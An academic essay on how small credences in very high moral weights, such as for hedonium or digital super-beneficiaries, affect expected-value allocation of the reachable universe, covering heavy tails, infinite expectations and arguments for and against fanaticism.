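# Small Credences in Very High Moral Weight and the Allocation of Cosmic Resources

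## Moral weight, expected value and the resources at stake

A being's moral weight is a number for how much its good or bad counts compared with a typical human's. If a hen has a moral weight of 0.1, an hour of contentment for ten hens counts as much as an hour for one person. Debates about animal welfare have made weights below 1 familiar. The definition also allows weights above 1, and some philosophers think that future technology could produce minds that count for far more than ours, or physical systems that hold far more valuable experience than a human body.

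This possibility creates a problem for anyone allocating a large stock of resources. Suppose a civilization can settle other galaxies and must choose what to fill them with. It could choose flourishing people, or an unfamiliar kind of mind that probably matters very little but has a small chance of mattering a million times more than people do for the same amount of matter and energy. If value adds up across the universe, and the right choice is the one with the highest expected value, that small chance can determine how all the resources are used. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this conclusion, and those who reject it disagree about which assumption to give up.

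### Two ways to outweigh a human

A mind could outweigh a human because it benefits more or because its benefits count for more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls the first kind of mind a super-beneficiary, meaning that it turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. It calls the second a super-patient, meaning that it has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger than ours. Suppose a person and another mind listen to the same music, using the same resources. The other mind is a super-beneficiary if it enjoys the music a thousand times as much, and a super-patient if it enjoys the music equally but its enjoyment ought to count a thousand times as much.

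Super-patients are the more contested idea. Some philosophers hold that humans have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it. Shelly Kagan, whose work Shulman and Bostrom discuss, holds that status depends on psychological attributes and potentials, which could reach superhuman degrees. On Kagan's account status works as a multiplier, so a mind that benefits ten times as much as a human, and whose benefits count ten times as much, has 100 times a human's moral weight. Other accounts treat high status as a source of special duties or prohibitions, which can't be expressed as a single number, so the arithmetic of moral weights doesn't apply to them.

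In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a "utility monster" that gains more well-being from any resource than others lose by giving it up. He used it as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The theory apparently implies that everyone else should give the monster everything they have.

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, thought the utility monster a poor objection. Giving it all of humanity's resources would produce the most happiness only if its life were millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He argued that nobody can imagine such a life, so nobody can use it to test a moral principle. But a large enough population whose lives contain only "muzak and potatoes" and are barely worth living would have more total happiness than ten billion people with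 excellent lives. Parfit called this population another utility monster, one that we can imagine, and thought it a serious difficulty for any view that simply adds up well-being.

He also argued that, with the world's actual resources, a vast population of barely good lives would not yield the greatest possible sum of happiness, because so much would go on bringing each person up to the level at which life begins to be worth living. Someone with a fixed stock of resources needs to know how much value each unit produces, which depends on the resources a mind requires as well as on its moral weight.

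The number of minds is easy to confuse with how efficiently they use resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* defines a super-beneficiary as an individual that is good at converting resources into well-being, but the first route to that status it lists is that digital minds (minds that run on computers) can multiply very fast. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for the research firm Arb Research, objects that a large number of minds doesn't show that they are efficient, either individually or as a group.

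Measuring moral weight per unit of resource removes the ambiguity. A mind with a thousandth of a human's moral weight that needs only a millionth of the resources yields 1,000 times as much value per unit as a human. A mind with 1,000 times a human's weight that needs a million times the resources yields a thousandth as much value per unit. We assign a weight of 1 per unit of resource to human-like lives, meaning flourishing minds whose value we can take as known, and compare other minds with them.

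### Matter arranged for experience

An optimized experience substrate, more commonly called hedonium, is matter arranged to produce as much valuable experience as possible per unit of resource. The EA Forum wiki entry *Hedonium* traces the term "hedonium" to a 2012 essay by Shulman. He also defined "dolorium", the counterpart that produces as much pain as possible.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described how an artificial intelligence with pleasure as its only final goal might make hedonium. It would turn matter into hardware optimized for computation and run euphoric digital minds on it. To free resources for more pleasure, it would leave out every faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps including memory, language, perception and planning, until little beyond reward circuitry remained. It could save more resources by simulating that circuitry without the lower-level neural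 detail, looking up the answers to common computations in a stored table, and letting many minds share most of the same machinery.

Building such a thing is most attractive on a view that is linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources, used in the same way, produce twice the value. On a linear view, each parcel of matter contributes its value separately. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, conclude that there must then be some most "value-efficient" arrangement, and that the best possible future repeats it as many times as possible. They leave open what the arrangement would be. It might be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Someone who thinks value consists in pleasant experience has a clear reason to want the sugar cubes everywhere, if they produce it most efficiently.

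On a "person-affecting" view, morality gives us reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people, so leaving the substrate unbuilt is no loss to anyone. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people reject. The Arb Research post argues that this reply is too quick, because one can accept that an act may be good without being better for any particular person and still deny that adding happy people is good. The case for the substrate therefore also requires the claim that good new lives or experiences add value to the world.

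It also depends on two claims about minds. Computer hardware, or whatever else the minds run on, must be able to support experience, and a second run of the same program must add as much experience as the first. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively put forward both claims in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. But they also propose that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. If so, stripping a mind down to its reward circuitry may also remove most of its experience.

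People also disagree about what makes a life good. A hedonist, who thinks only the quality of experience matters, might see a universe of rich and varied human lives as an enormous waste. For someone who values friendship, knowledge or autonomy for their own sake, a universe of "happiness machines" could lose almost everything that matters, as Moorhouse and MacAskill observe. According to *Hedonium*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, where the idea has long circulated, some people welcome the prospect and others take its unattractiveness as evidence that happiness is not the only thing of value. A careful person could well conclude that the substrate probably has very little value but might have an immense amount.

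### Expected value

The standard way to choose under this kind of uncertainty is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose a market trader can take an indoor stall that earns a sure £100, or an outdoor pitch that earns £300 on a dry day and £20 on a wet one. If the chance of a dry day is 40%, the outdoor pitch has an expected value of 0.4 × £300 + 0.6 × £20 = £132. A trader who cares only about average takings should go outside, even though she would have earned more indoors on six days in ten.

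The same calculation applies to moral weights. The expected weight of a kind of mind per unit of resource is the sum of its possible weights, each multiplied by its probability. The comparison with the trader is imperfect because she trades on many days, so her gains on some can offset her losses on others, while a civilization allocates the universe once.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value by gambles, so that one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and human extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. By the same method, a substrate has a weight of 1,000 relative to human-like lives if a 1-in-1,000 chance of a galaxy of it, with an empty galaxy otherwise, is exactly as good as a guaranteed galaxy of human-like lives. On this definition, someone who would turn down every gamble at such odds does not give the substrate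 a weight of 1,000, however wonderful she thinks its experiences would be.

### The size of the reachable universe

The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. Using an estimate of the density of galaxies, he calculates that about 17.5 billion lie within the limit, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. That is about 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, and roughly three of them become unreachable each year.

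A separate estimate in the astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* provides a rough check. It implies that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Across 20 billion galaxies, that is 100 billion stars per galaxy, which is reasonable for a large galaxy.

A real civilization would get less than this. The limit applies to signals and ships that leave now at the speed of light, and Ord's figures are based on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. About 98% of the matter within reach is dark matter or thin plasma between the galaxies, which may be impossible to use.

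Still, on a linear view, anything local looks negligible at this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that an ideal society spread over the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that the other galaxies would not otherwise go to extremely good uses.

### Two cases

Suppose a civilization must divide the reachable universe between human-like lives, which are certain to have a moral weight of 1 per unit of resource, and an optimized experience substrate whose weight per unit is unknown. The table shows two versions of this choice, using illustrative numbers.

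| | One-in-ten-thousand case | One-in-ten case |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the substrate has a very high weight | 1/10,000 | 1/10 |
| Weight per unit of resource if so | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight per unit of resource otherwise | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected weight | about 100 | about 100 |

In the one-in-ten-thousand case, the very high weight contributes 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 to the expected weight, and the much more likely low weight contributes about 0.01. In the one-in-ten case, the very high weight contributes 1/10 × 1,000, also 100, and the low weight contributes 0.009. In both cases, nearly all of the expected weight comes from the less likely possibility, which tends to happen when some of the possible values are extreme.

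If the civilization converts all 20 billion galaxies in the one-in-ten-thousand case, there is a 99.99% chance that the result is worth no more than 200 million galaxies of human-like lives, a loss of at least 99% of what the civilization could have had for certain. Otherwise the result is worth 20 quadrillion such galaxies. In the one-in-ten case, the chance of that loss is 90%, and the result is otherwise worth 20 trillion such galaxies. People routinely act on one-in-ten chances and often disregard one-in-ten-thousand chances, but anyone who goes by expected weight alone must treat the two cases alike.

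A civilization could also split the galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They calculate that, measured by total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything, and from an ordinary human perspective it may be more than 90% as desirable as humans keeping everything. The Arb Research post criticizes them for not explaining the 90% figure, which presumably rests on extra wealth mattering less to people who already have a great deal. Humans would still have two million of 20 billion galaxies.

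Someone who strictly maximizes expected value would refuse to give even two million galaxies to human-like lives. In both cases, each galaxy used this way has a value of 1 when it could have had an expected value of about 100, so the two million together would give up as much expected value as nearly 200 million galaxies of human-like lives would provide. Should everything go to a substrate that probably matters a hundredth as much as the lives it would displace?

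## Why the most extreme estimates dominate the average

A strict maximizer of expected value would answer yes in both cases, and a short piece of algebra explains why.

### Why nothing gets shared

Let x be the share of the reachable universe that goes to the substrate, and let m be the substrate's expected weight per unit of resource. Human-like lives have a weight of 1, so the remaining share contributes 1 − x. The substrate contributes mx. If a universe filled with human-like lives is worth 1, the total expected value is

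(1 − x) + mx = 1 + (m − 1)x.

The total is a straight line in x. If m is above 1, every galaxy given to the substrate raises the total by the same amount, so the best x is 1. If m is below 1, the line slopes down, so the best x is 0. If m is exactly 1, every division is equally good.

Maximizing expected value means giving all the galaxies to one use instead of dividing them in proportion to credences. In the one-in-ten case, giving the substrate 10% of the galaxies has an expected value of 0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, against 100 for converting everything. Credence matters only because it helps determine whether m is above or below 1. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, m stays above 1 until the credence falls to about one in a million. A civilization's credence could therefore fall about a hundredfold without changing its plans, but a slight further drop would lead it to move all 20 billion galaxies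 to human-like lives.

Investors usually split their money because extra wealth matters less to them the more they have. They accept a lower average return in exchange for fewer disastrous results. That reason doesn't apply on a linear view, where each extra unit of resources adds the same value. If there were fifty candidate substrates, all the resources would go to the one with the highest expected weight, even if its expected weight were only a hundredth of a percent higher than the next.

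### How wide uncertainty raises the average

Both cases put credence on only two possible weights, but a person who was really unsure would spread it over a range. It is natural to think of that range in factors of ten, because the moral weight per unit of resource is the product of how many minds a unit of matter can support, how intense their experiences are and how much those experiences count. Errors in these factors multiply, so an estimate may be as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

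When an estimate could be too high or too low by the same factor, the uncertainty raises the average. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) makes this point about estimates of how many people will ever live, and it also applies to moral weight. Suppose the best estimate of a moral weight is 1, with equal credence that the truth is 0.1 or 10. The average is 5.05. If the error could be a hundredfold in either direction, the average is about 50. The low value can be at most 1 below the best estimate, because a weight cannot fall below zero unless the experiences are bad, while the high value can be any amount above it.

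Tarsney accepts that enormous estimates often come from over-simple models, and that adding detail tends to shrink them. He replies that someone who doubts a model still has some credence in its estimate, and a small fraction of an enormous number can be enormous. This argument depends on the uncertainty being roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Evidence that rules out only the high values lowers the average, however unsure we remain about the rest.

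The standard model of such uncertainty is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the weight follows a bell curve. Its median, the value with half the credence on each side, is the natural "best guess". Its mean, which is the expected weight, exceeds the median by a factor of

exp(s²/2),

where s is the standard deviation of the weight's natural logarithm. A factor of ten is about 2.303 in natural-log units. If the standard deviation is one factor of ten, about two-thirds of the credence lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median, and the mean is exp(2.303²/2), or about 14 times the median. Because s is squared, each widening of the range has a larger effect than the one before.

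| Standard deviation | Mean ÷ median | Half the expected weight comes from weights above | Total probability of those weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor of ten | 14 | 200 × median | 1 in 94 |
| Two factors of ten | 40,000 | 1.6 billion × median | 2 in a million |
| Three factors of ten | 23 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ × median | 2.5 in a trillion |

Suppose the median is 0.01, the substrate's likely weight in both of our cases. If the standard deviation is 1.3 factors of ten, the expected weight is 0.88 and every galaxy goes to human-like lives. If it is 1.4, the expected weight is 1.8 and every galaxy goes to the substrate. Few people could say whether 1.3 or 1.4 better describes their own uncertainty.

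The problem would also be hard to notice in a simulation. Someone who drew 10,000 possible weights at random from the distribution in the second row would have only about a 2% chance of drawing any from the region that supplies half the mean. In most runs, the sample average would be far too low.

A product of uncertain factors can be skewed even if it isn't lognormal. In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Almost three-quarters of futures fall below the average. The skew is mild because no future can score above 1, whereas the upper limit on moral weights is uncertain.

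### The tenfold test

How much the extremes contribute depends on how quickly credence falls as weight rises. A power law makes the relationship easy to see. Suppose the weight is at least 1, and the probability that it is at least w is

P(weight ≥ w) = w^−a.

The constant a sets how fast credence falls as moral weight increases. At a = 2, the weight is a hundred times less likely to exceed a threshold ten times as high. If a is above 1, the mean is a/(a − 1), and weights above w account for a fraction w^(1 − a) of it. The most extreme 1% of possibilities therefore account for a fraction 0.01^(1 − 1/a) of the mean.

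| a | Fall in credence for each tenfold rise in weight | Mean | Share of the mean from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100-fold | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32-fold | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 12.6-fold | 11 | 66% |
| 1 | 10-fold | infinite | undefined |

At a = 1.1, a quarter of the mean comes from weights above a million, which have a total probability of about 1 in 4 million. At a = 1, the mean is infinite because every tenfold band of weights (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) adds the same amount to it, and there are infinitely many bands. Each band is a tenth as likely as the one before it, but its weights are ten times as large. When a is below 1, each band adds more than the one before it.

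For any set of credences, the most extreme estimates dominate the average unless credence falls more than tenfold for each tenfold rise in weight. Our two cases sit exactly on this boundary. From the one-in-ten case to the one-in-ten-thousand case, the weight rises a thousandfold and the credence falls a thousandfold, so both have an expected weight of about 100. Someone who held both credences and added a one-in-ten-million credence in a weight of a billion would have an expected weight of about 300, and each further step of the same kind would add another 100.

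A distribution that only just passes the test can still have an average that depends heavily on extreme estimates, as the row for a = 1.1 shows. A distribution can also fail over a long range before it passes. A lognormal with a standard deviation of two factors of ten fails until the weight reaches 1.6 billion times the median. Half the mean comes from weights above that point and half from weights below it. Beyond it, credence falls fast enough that each successive band adds less to the mean.

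Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, described the same contest between falling probabilities and rising damages. He compared two probability curves for how much the planet would warm if greenhouse gas concentrations doubled, a power law and a normal distribution (bell curve). He fitted both to a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, so ordinary experience would do little to distinguish them. But the power law gives a 1.4% chance of warming of at least 10°C, 20,000 times the 7 in 10 million given by the normal distribution.

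In Weitzman's problem, a fat tail of possible warming has little effect unless extreme warming also does severe damage. He complained that a standard formula put the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19% of world output. Moral weights need no separate assumption about severity. On a linear view, a tenfold rise in weight is by definition a tenfold rise in value, so only a fall in credence can limit how much the highest weights add to the average.

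Weitzman uses "fat-tailed" more loosely than the tenfold test requires. His power law has an exponent of about 3, so it passes the test easily, and the top 1% of its values supply only about 5% of the average. We call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare extreme values supply much of its average.

### Doubt about the tail itself

A cautious person might not know whether to use a fat-tailed distribution. Moorhouse and MacAskill, citing earlier work by Weitzman, claim that this uncertainty is enough to make the person's expected distribution fat-tailed.

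The average of two probability curves eventually falls only as fast as the slower one. If someone gives Weitzman's power law a credence of only 1% and the normal distribution 99%, the combined chance of at least 10°C of warming is 0.014%, still 200 times the chance under the normal distribution alone. Reducing the credence in the power law lowers the tail but doesn't make it fall any faster, so the power law still supplies most of the probability of sufficiently extreme warming.

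Learning from evidence may not remove the problem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about a model's parameters fattens the tails of its predictions, even after updating on the evidence. Evidence comes mostly from the normal range of experience and provides little information about events far outside it, so beliefs about the extremes continue to depend on initial assumptions. With thin tails, an analyst can ignore everything beyond some point and still have a good approximation, but Weitzman held that this is not guaranteed in general for fat tails.

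The same effect appears if we are unsure how wide the distribution should be. Suppose someone has equal credence that the lognormal's standard deviation is one or two orders of magnitude. Using the midpoint, 1.5, would put the mean at about 390 times the median. Averaging the means of the two distributions puts it at about 20,000 times the median, because the wider distribution contributes nearly all of the total.

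But Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim concerns the shape of the distribution, and the allocation depends on the size of the mean. Someone could have a 99% credence that the substrate has a weight of 0.01, and a 1% credence that its weight follows a power law with a = 1.1. The combined distribution has a fat tail, but the expected weight is only 0.12, so every galaxy should go to human-like lives. If a is 1.01 instead, the expected weight is 1.02 and every galaxy should go to the substrate. Uncertainty about the tail changes the allocation only if the tail is heavy enough, or the credence in it large enough, to lift the mean above 1.

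### Many designs, or one design of unknown worth

The distribution of value across designs, or ways of arranging matter, could be heavy-tailed. So could the distribution of credence over what a single design is worth, and the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose engineers have 10,000 designs and know the weight of each. One has a weight of 1,000,000 per unit of resource and the others have a weight of 0.01. The average is about 100, but it doesn't matter, because the civilization will build the best design and get 1,000,000 per unit for certain. Now suppose there is only one design, a substrate with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of having a weight of 1,000,000 and a weight of 0.01 otherwise. The average is still about 100, but the civilization will almost certainly get 0.01.

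Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that the value produced per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed across the ways a civilization might use them, as wealth is across people, so the best uses would achieve far more than almost all the others. They conclude that a future which fails to find the best uses is likely to lose most of the value it could have had. That gives a civilization a reason to search hard for the best uses, but not necessarily to gamble on any particular one, since that depends on how much we know about its value.

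In the one-in-ten-thousand case, a civilization that could learn the substrate's true weight before allocating anything would build it only if the weight were high, and otherwise choose human-like lives. Its expected value would be about 101, compared with about 100 for converting everything without knowing the weight. A strict expected-value maximizer would therefore give up no more than about 1% of its resources to learn the weight, even though doing so would remove a 99.99% chance of a terrible loss.

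Spreading resources among several uncertain designs can also help. If 10,000 designs each have the credences of the one-in-ten-thousand case, their expected weights are equal, so dividing the universe evenly among them does not lower its expected value. If their weights are also independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one design has the high weight, which would make the universe worth about 100 times as much as one filled with human-like lives. But the weights are unlikely to be independent. If the main doubt is whether very simple minds have valuable experience, it applies to every simple design at once, which removes most of the protection that spreading provides.

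### When the average is infinite

When a is 1 or less, the substrate's expected weight m is infinite, so the total (1 − x) + mx is infinite for every x above zero. Giving the substrate a single galaxy then has the same infinite expected value as giving it all 20 billion. Maximizing expected value therefore no longer favors giving it everything, as it did when m was 1.01.

Comparing two substrates is no easier. *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers 2002) describes two envelopes filled separately by the same procedure. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and puts in 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on the nth flip. Each envelope's expected contents are infinite, but its actual contents are always finite. So whatever amount you find in the first envelope, you should expect more in the second. It seems to follow that you should switch before opening either, which is absurd, because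 the same procedure filled both.

Chalmers concluded that one option can be better than another given every possible value of some unknown quantity without being better overall. A civilization choosing between two substrates of infinite expected weight would face this problem. Whichever it chose, it would wish it had chosen the other once it learned what its choice was actually worth.

A ceiling on how much a unit of resource can matter would make the average finite, but the average would then depend mostly on the ceiling. If a = 0.5 and any weight above the ceiling is counted as equal to it, a ceiling of a million gives an expected weight of about 2,000, and a ceiling of a trillion gives about 2 million. Unless someone can justify a particular ceiling, the expected weight reflects little more than a guess about where the ceiling lies.

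The problem is worse if the substrate's experiences might be extremely bad. The expected gains and expected losses may then both be infinite, which leaves their difference undefined. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, illustrates this with the Pasadena game, in which the prizes alternate between gains and losses. Weighted by their probabilities, the prizes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and adding these terms in a different order can give any total. An option with an undefined expectation is not better than, worse than or equal to any option, even an identical one.

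Any nonzero credence in such a game makes the whole expectation undefined. Giving the game a credence of zero would avoid this, and Wilkinson thinks that could be reasonable. He points out that a requirement never to rule out any possible probability distribution over outcomes is stronger and less plausible than a requirement never to rule out any possible outcome.

He finds more reason to worry in a model of the distant future in which life spreads into clusters too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster either founds new ones or dies out. In his simplest version, the average year in a cluster is as likely to be bad as good. The probabilities of extreme values for the whole future then fall too slowly for an average to exist. If we give the model any credence at all, we can't use expected value to compare any options, or even to show that saving a child's life is better than doing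 nothing.

Wilkinson considers several ways of extending expected value to such cases. One method orders the possible results of each of two options from worst to best, subtracts one option's results from the other's at each point, and averages the differences. If a substrate has infinite expected weight and no risk of very bad experiences, this method again favors giving it all the resources, because the average difference between giving it everything and giving it half is infinite. When both tails are too heavy, the average difference is undefined too.

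A stronger extension removes equal amounts of probability from the best and worst outcomes, averages the rest, and takes the limit of that average as the amounts removed shrink to zero. Wilkinson shows that it can rank all his problem cases. Its drawback is that mixing two options with the same third option can reverse their order, which cannot happen under ordinary expected value. If the extreme gains and losses balance exactly around zero, they cancel and the substrate's value is 0, so all the galaxies go to human-like lives. If the good tail is even slightly heavier than the bad one, the average grows without limit, and all the galaxies go to the substrate.

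## The case for following expected value to the end

Both cases have finite expected values, so they avoid the problems of infinite and undefined expectations. A strict maximizer of expected value would give every galaxy to the substrate, even though the result would probably be worth a hundredth as much as a universe of human-like lives (the chance of this is 99.99% in the one-in-ten-thousand case and 90% in the one-in-ten case). The maximizer would still choose the substrate even if the civilization could instead fill every galaxy, at no risk, with lives worth 100 times as much as flourishing human ones, because the substrate's expected weight is slightly above 100 in both cases.

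Philosophers often treat verdicts like this as a reason to abandon expected value. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for such verdicts from premises that many of those philosophers accept. It defends fanaticism, the thesis that for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the sure good.

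His example is a donor with $2,000. One charity distributes bednets and will certainly use the money to prevent one death from malaria. The other researches ways to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. There is a tiny chance that the research will succeed only because of the donation, and success would let infinitely many blissful lives run on positronium. Someone who adds up well-being and maximizes expected value must fund the research, even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

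Wilkinson admits that he finds the conclusion counterintuitive, but he thinks we should put little trust in intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These errors are more relevant to the one-in-ten-thousand case than to a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Drivers sensibly wear seat belts on journeys with much less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring them. But wearing a seat belt sacrifices almost nothing, while choosing the substrate would probably sacrifice 99% of the value of a universe.

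A seat belt also has a lifetime of journeys in which it might prove useful. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that because we live only once, and briefly, we have no reason to follow a policy that works out well only over a vast number of repetitions. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless choices by many agents, whose long shots will average out if they all maximize expected value. This reply doesn't help much with the substrate. If its experiences are nearly worthless, that is true in every galaxy and for every civilization that makes it, so all the gambles on it succeed or fail together.

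### A chain of acceptable trades

Wilkinson's simplest argument, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, begins with saving one life for certain. Someone offers to replace this with a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives, and accepting seems clearly right. The next offer multiplies the probability by 0.999999 again and raises the number of lives to 10 to the power of 10 billion, which seems better still. After about 9.2 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 10,000, and enough further trades bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

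If every trade is an improvement, the last gamble seems to be better than the sure good. This inference assumes transitivity, which means that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. The other premise, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs, is that there is some fixed proportion, such as 0.999999, by which we can always multiply the probability of a good and get a better option, provided that the good grows enough.

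The proportion has to be fixed. Suppose someone would give up a millionth of her chance at the first trade, half a millionth at the second, a quarter of a millionth at the third, and so on. She could accept infinitely many trades and still have a 99.9998% chance of success.

Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore reject transitivity or Minimal Tradeoffs. Wilkinson concedes that rejecting Minimal Tradeoffs might not seem so bad, because the only obvious drawback is a clash with intuition. Someone could hold that, past some point, no increase in the prize makes up for any further loss of probability.

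The chain also leaves open how large the prize must be, and both cases depend on that. Suppose a person will accept a 10% cut in her chance of success whenever the prize doubles. She is a fanatic, because by repeating the trade she would accept any probability, however small, for a large enough prize. But it takes 88 trades to go from certainty to a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and she then requires a weight of about 3 × 10²⁶. In the one-in-ten case she requires about 4 million, and the substrate offers 1,000. So she would give every galaxy to human-like lives in both cases.

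A maximizer of expected value will accept each 10% cut in probability if the prize grows by a little over 11%. Someone who accepts fanaticism must also accept a trade-off close to this one to reach the maximizer's verdict.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021), Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties. Reckless theories require us to give up a sure good, however great, for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Timid theories allow someone to turn down a possible gain of any size rather than accept slightly more risk. Non-transitive theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

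Suppose a civilization has a long series of plans for the universe, the first of which is certain to produce human-like lives. Each later plan has a 10% smaller chance of success than the one before it and a vastly higher moral weight if it succeeds. A reckless civilization goes through the whole series and chooses the last plan.

At some point, a timid civilization refuses the next plan, however much that plan would be worth. If it stops near the beginning, it behaves like the person in Francis's *Summary* who runs out of toilet paper because he won't risk being killed by a car on the way to the shops. If it stops at a 1-in-9,000 chance, it must explain why even a trillionfold increase in value could not make up for a fall to 1 in 10,000.

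A civilization with intransitive preferences might approve every step and still prefer the first plan to the last. Each plan would then be worse than some other, so it would have no plan to settle on. If it would give up one galaxy for each improvement, it could keep cycling through the plans until it had no galaxies left. Few philosophers find intransitivity attractive, so the serious choice is usually between recklessness and timidity.

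### Consistency at different scales

Wilkinson tries to show that timidity is harder to accept than it first appears. Anyone who rejects fanaticism thinks that, for some sure good and some small probability, no prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure good. Suppose the sure good is a universe of human-like lives and the probability is 1 in 10,000. If the sure good were instead a single planet of such lives, would a 1-in-10,000 chance of some enormous prize be better?

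Suppose the answer is yes, but the person refuses the gamble when both the planet and the prize are multiplied by whatever number turns the planet into a universe. The odds are the same, and so is the ratio between the prize and the sure good. She has violated a principle that Wilkinson calls Scale Independence, by which multiplying every value in two options by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged. He finds the principle hard to deny if each additional life is worth the same however many others exist. He also argues that adding up well-being gives no natural unit of value, so the theory has no basis for calling one scale large and another small.

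Suppose instead that no prize with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is better than even a trivial good for certain. Then any list of probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1, however closely spaced, must contain two neighbors such that no prize at the lower probability is better than any prize at the higher one. If the neighbors are 1% and 1.0001%, a 1% chance of a perfect universe is no better than a 1.0001% chance of one pleasant minute.

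An expected-value maximizer can also be sensitive to small differences. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, she moves all 20 billion galaxies when her credence in the high weight crosses about one in a million. But at that point the two uses of the galaxies are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one loses almost no expected value. By contrast, at the break that Wilkinson describes, a tiny difference in probability outweighs nearly all the value at stake.

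The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore small probabilities because people cannot measure their credences to four decimal places. He reasons that norms for real agents must allow some margin of error, so if we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small margin. Wilkinson replies that the new norm needs a margin of error too. By the same reasoning, we may then ignore anything below twice the original margin, then three times, and so on until we may ignore everything.

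A non-fanatic has some choice about which side of the dilemma to accept. Putting a ceiling on value violates Scale Independence, while ignoring probabilities below a threshold leads to the sudden break.

### Judgments that more knowledge would reverse

Wilkinson's strongest objection concerns value that our choices do not affect, such as the well-being of people who lived in the Indus Valley between 3300 and 1300 BCE. Someone who adds up all the well-being in the world must count those people, but nobody knows how well their lives went.

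If our uncertainty about their lives is wide enough, adding it to both options can make a long shot stochastically dominate a sure good. That is, the long shot gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Few decision theorists deny that we should prefer a stochastically dominant option, so even a person who rejects fanaticism must sometimes prefer the long shot.

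Now suppose she could learn, after years of archaeology, exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained. Whatever the answer, the long shot would no longer dominate once her uncertainty was gone, and she would go back to the sure good. She knows this before she starts digging, so she prefers the long shot today while certain that she would reject it if she knew more. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational, and more absurd than fanaticism.

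A fanatic can end up in much the same position. In Chalmers's two-envelope puzzle, she has no reason to prefer either envelope at first, but she knows that once she opens one she will prefer the other, however much she finds.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines Wilkinson's objection and a related argument from Beckstead and Thomas. He finds that premises leading to fanaticism in finite cases contradict one another once a gamble can have infinitely many possible results.

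Wilkinson could answer that opening an envelope reveals what one of the options contains, while archaeology reveals something that neither option affects. He could then condemn only judgments that we would reverse on learning facts of the second kind. This restriction seems natural, but it makes the objection depend on the idea that value our choices don't affect should not influence them. His companion argument from distant events rests on the same idea.

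### What is good for each possible mind

These arguments show at most that some prize would be large enough to justify pursuing it at a small probability. An argument from what is good for each individual goes further and supports the exact tradeoff between probability and value that expected value maximization requires. It relies on a principle called Anteriority, on which two options are equally good if they give every possible individual the same chances of the same lives, including the same chance of never existing. The rationale is that outcomes matter because of the individuals in them, so an option that is no better from anyone's point of view is no better overall.

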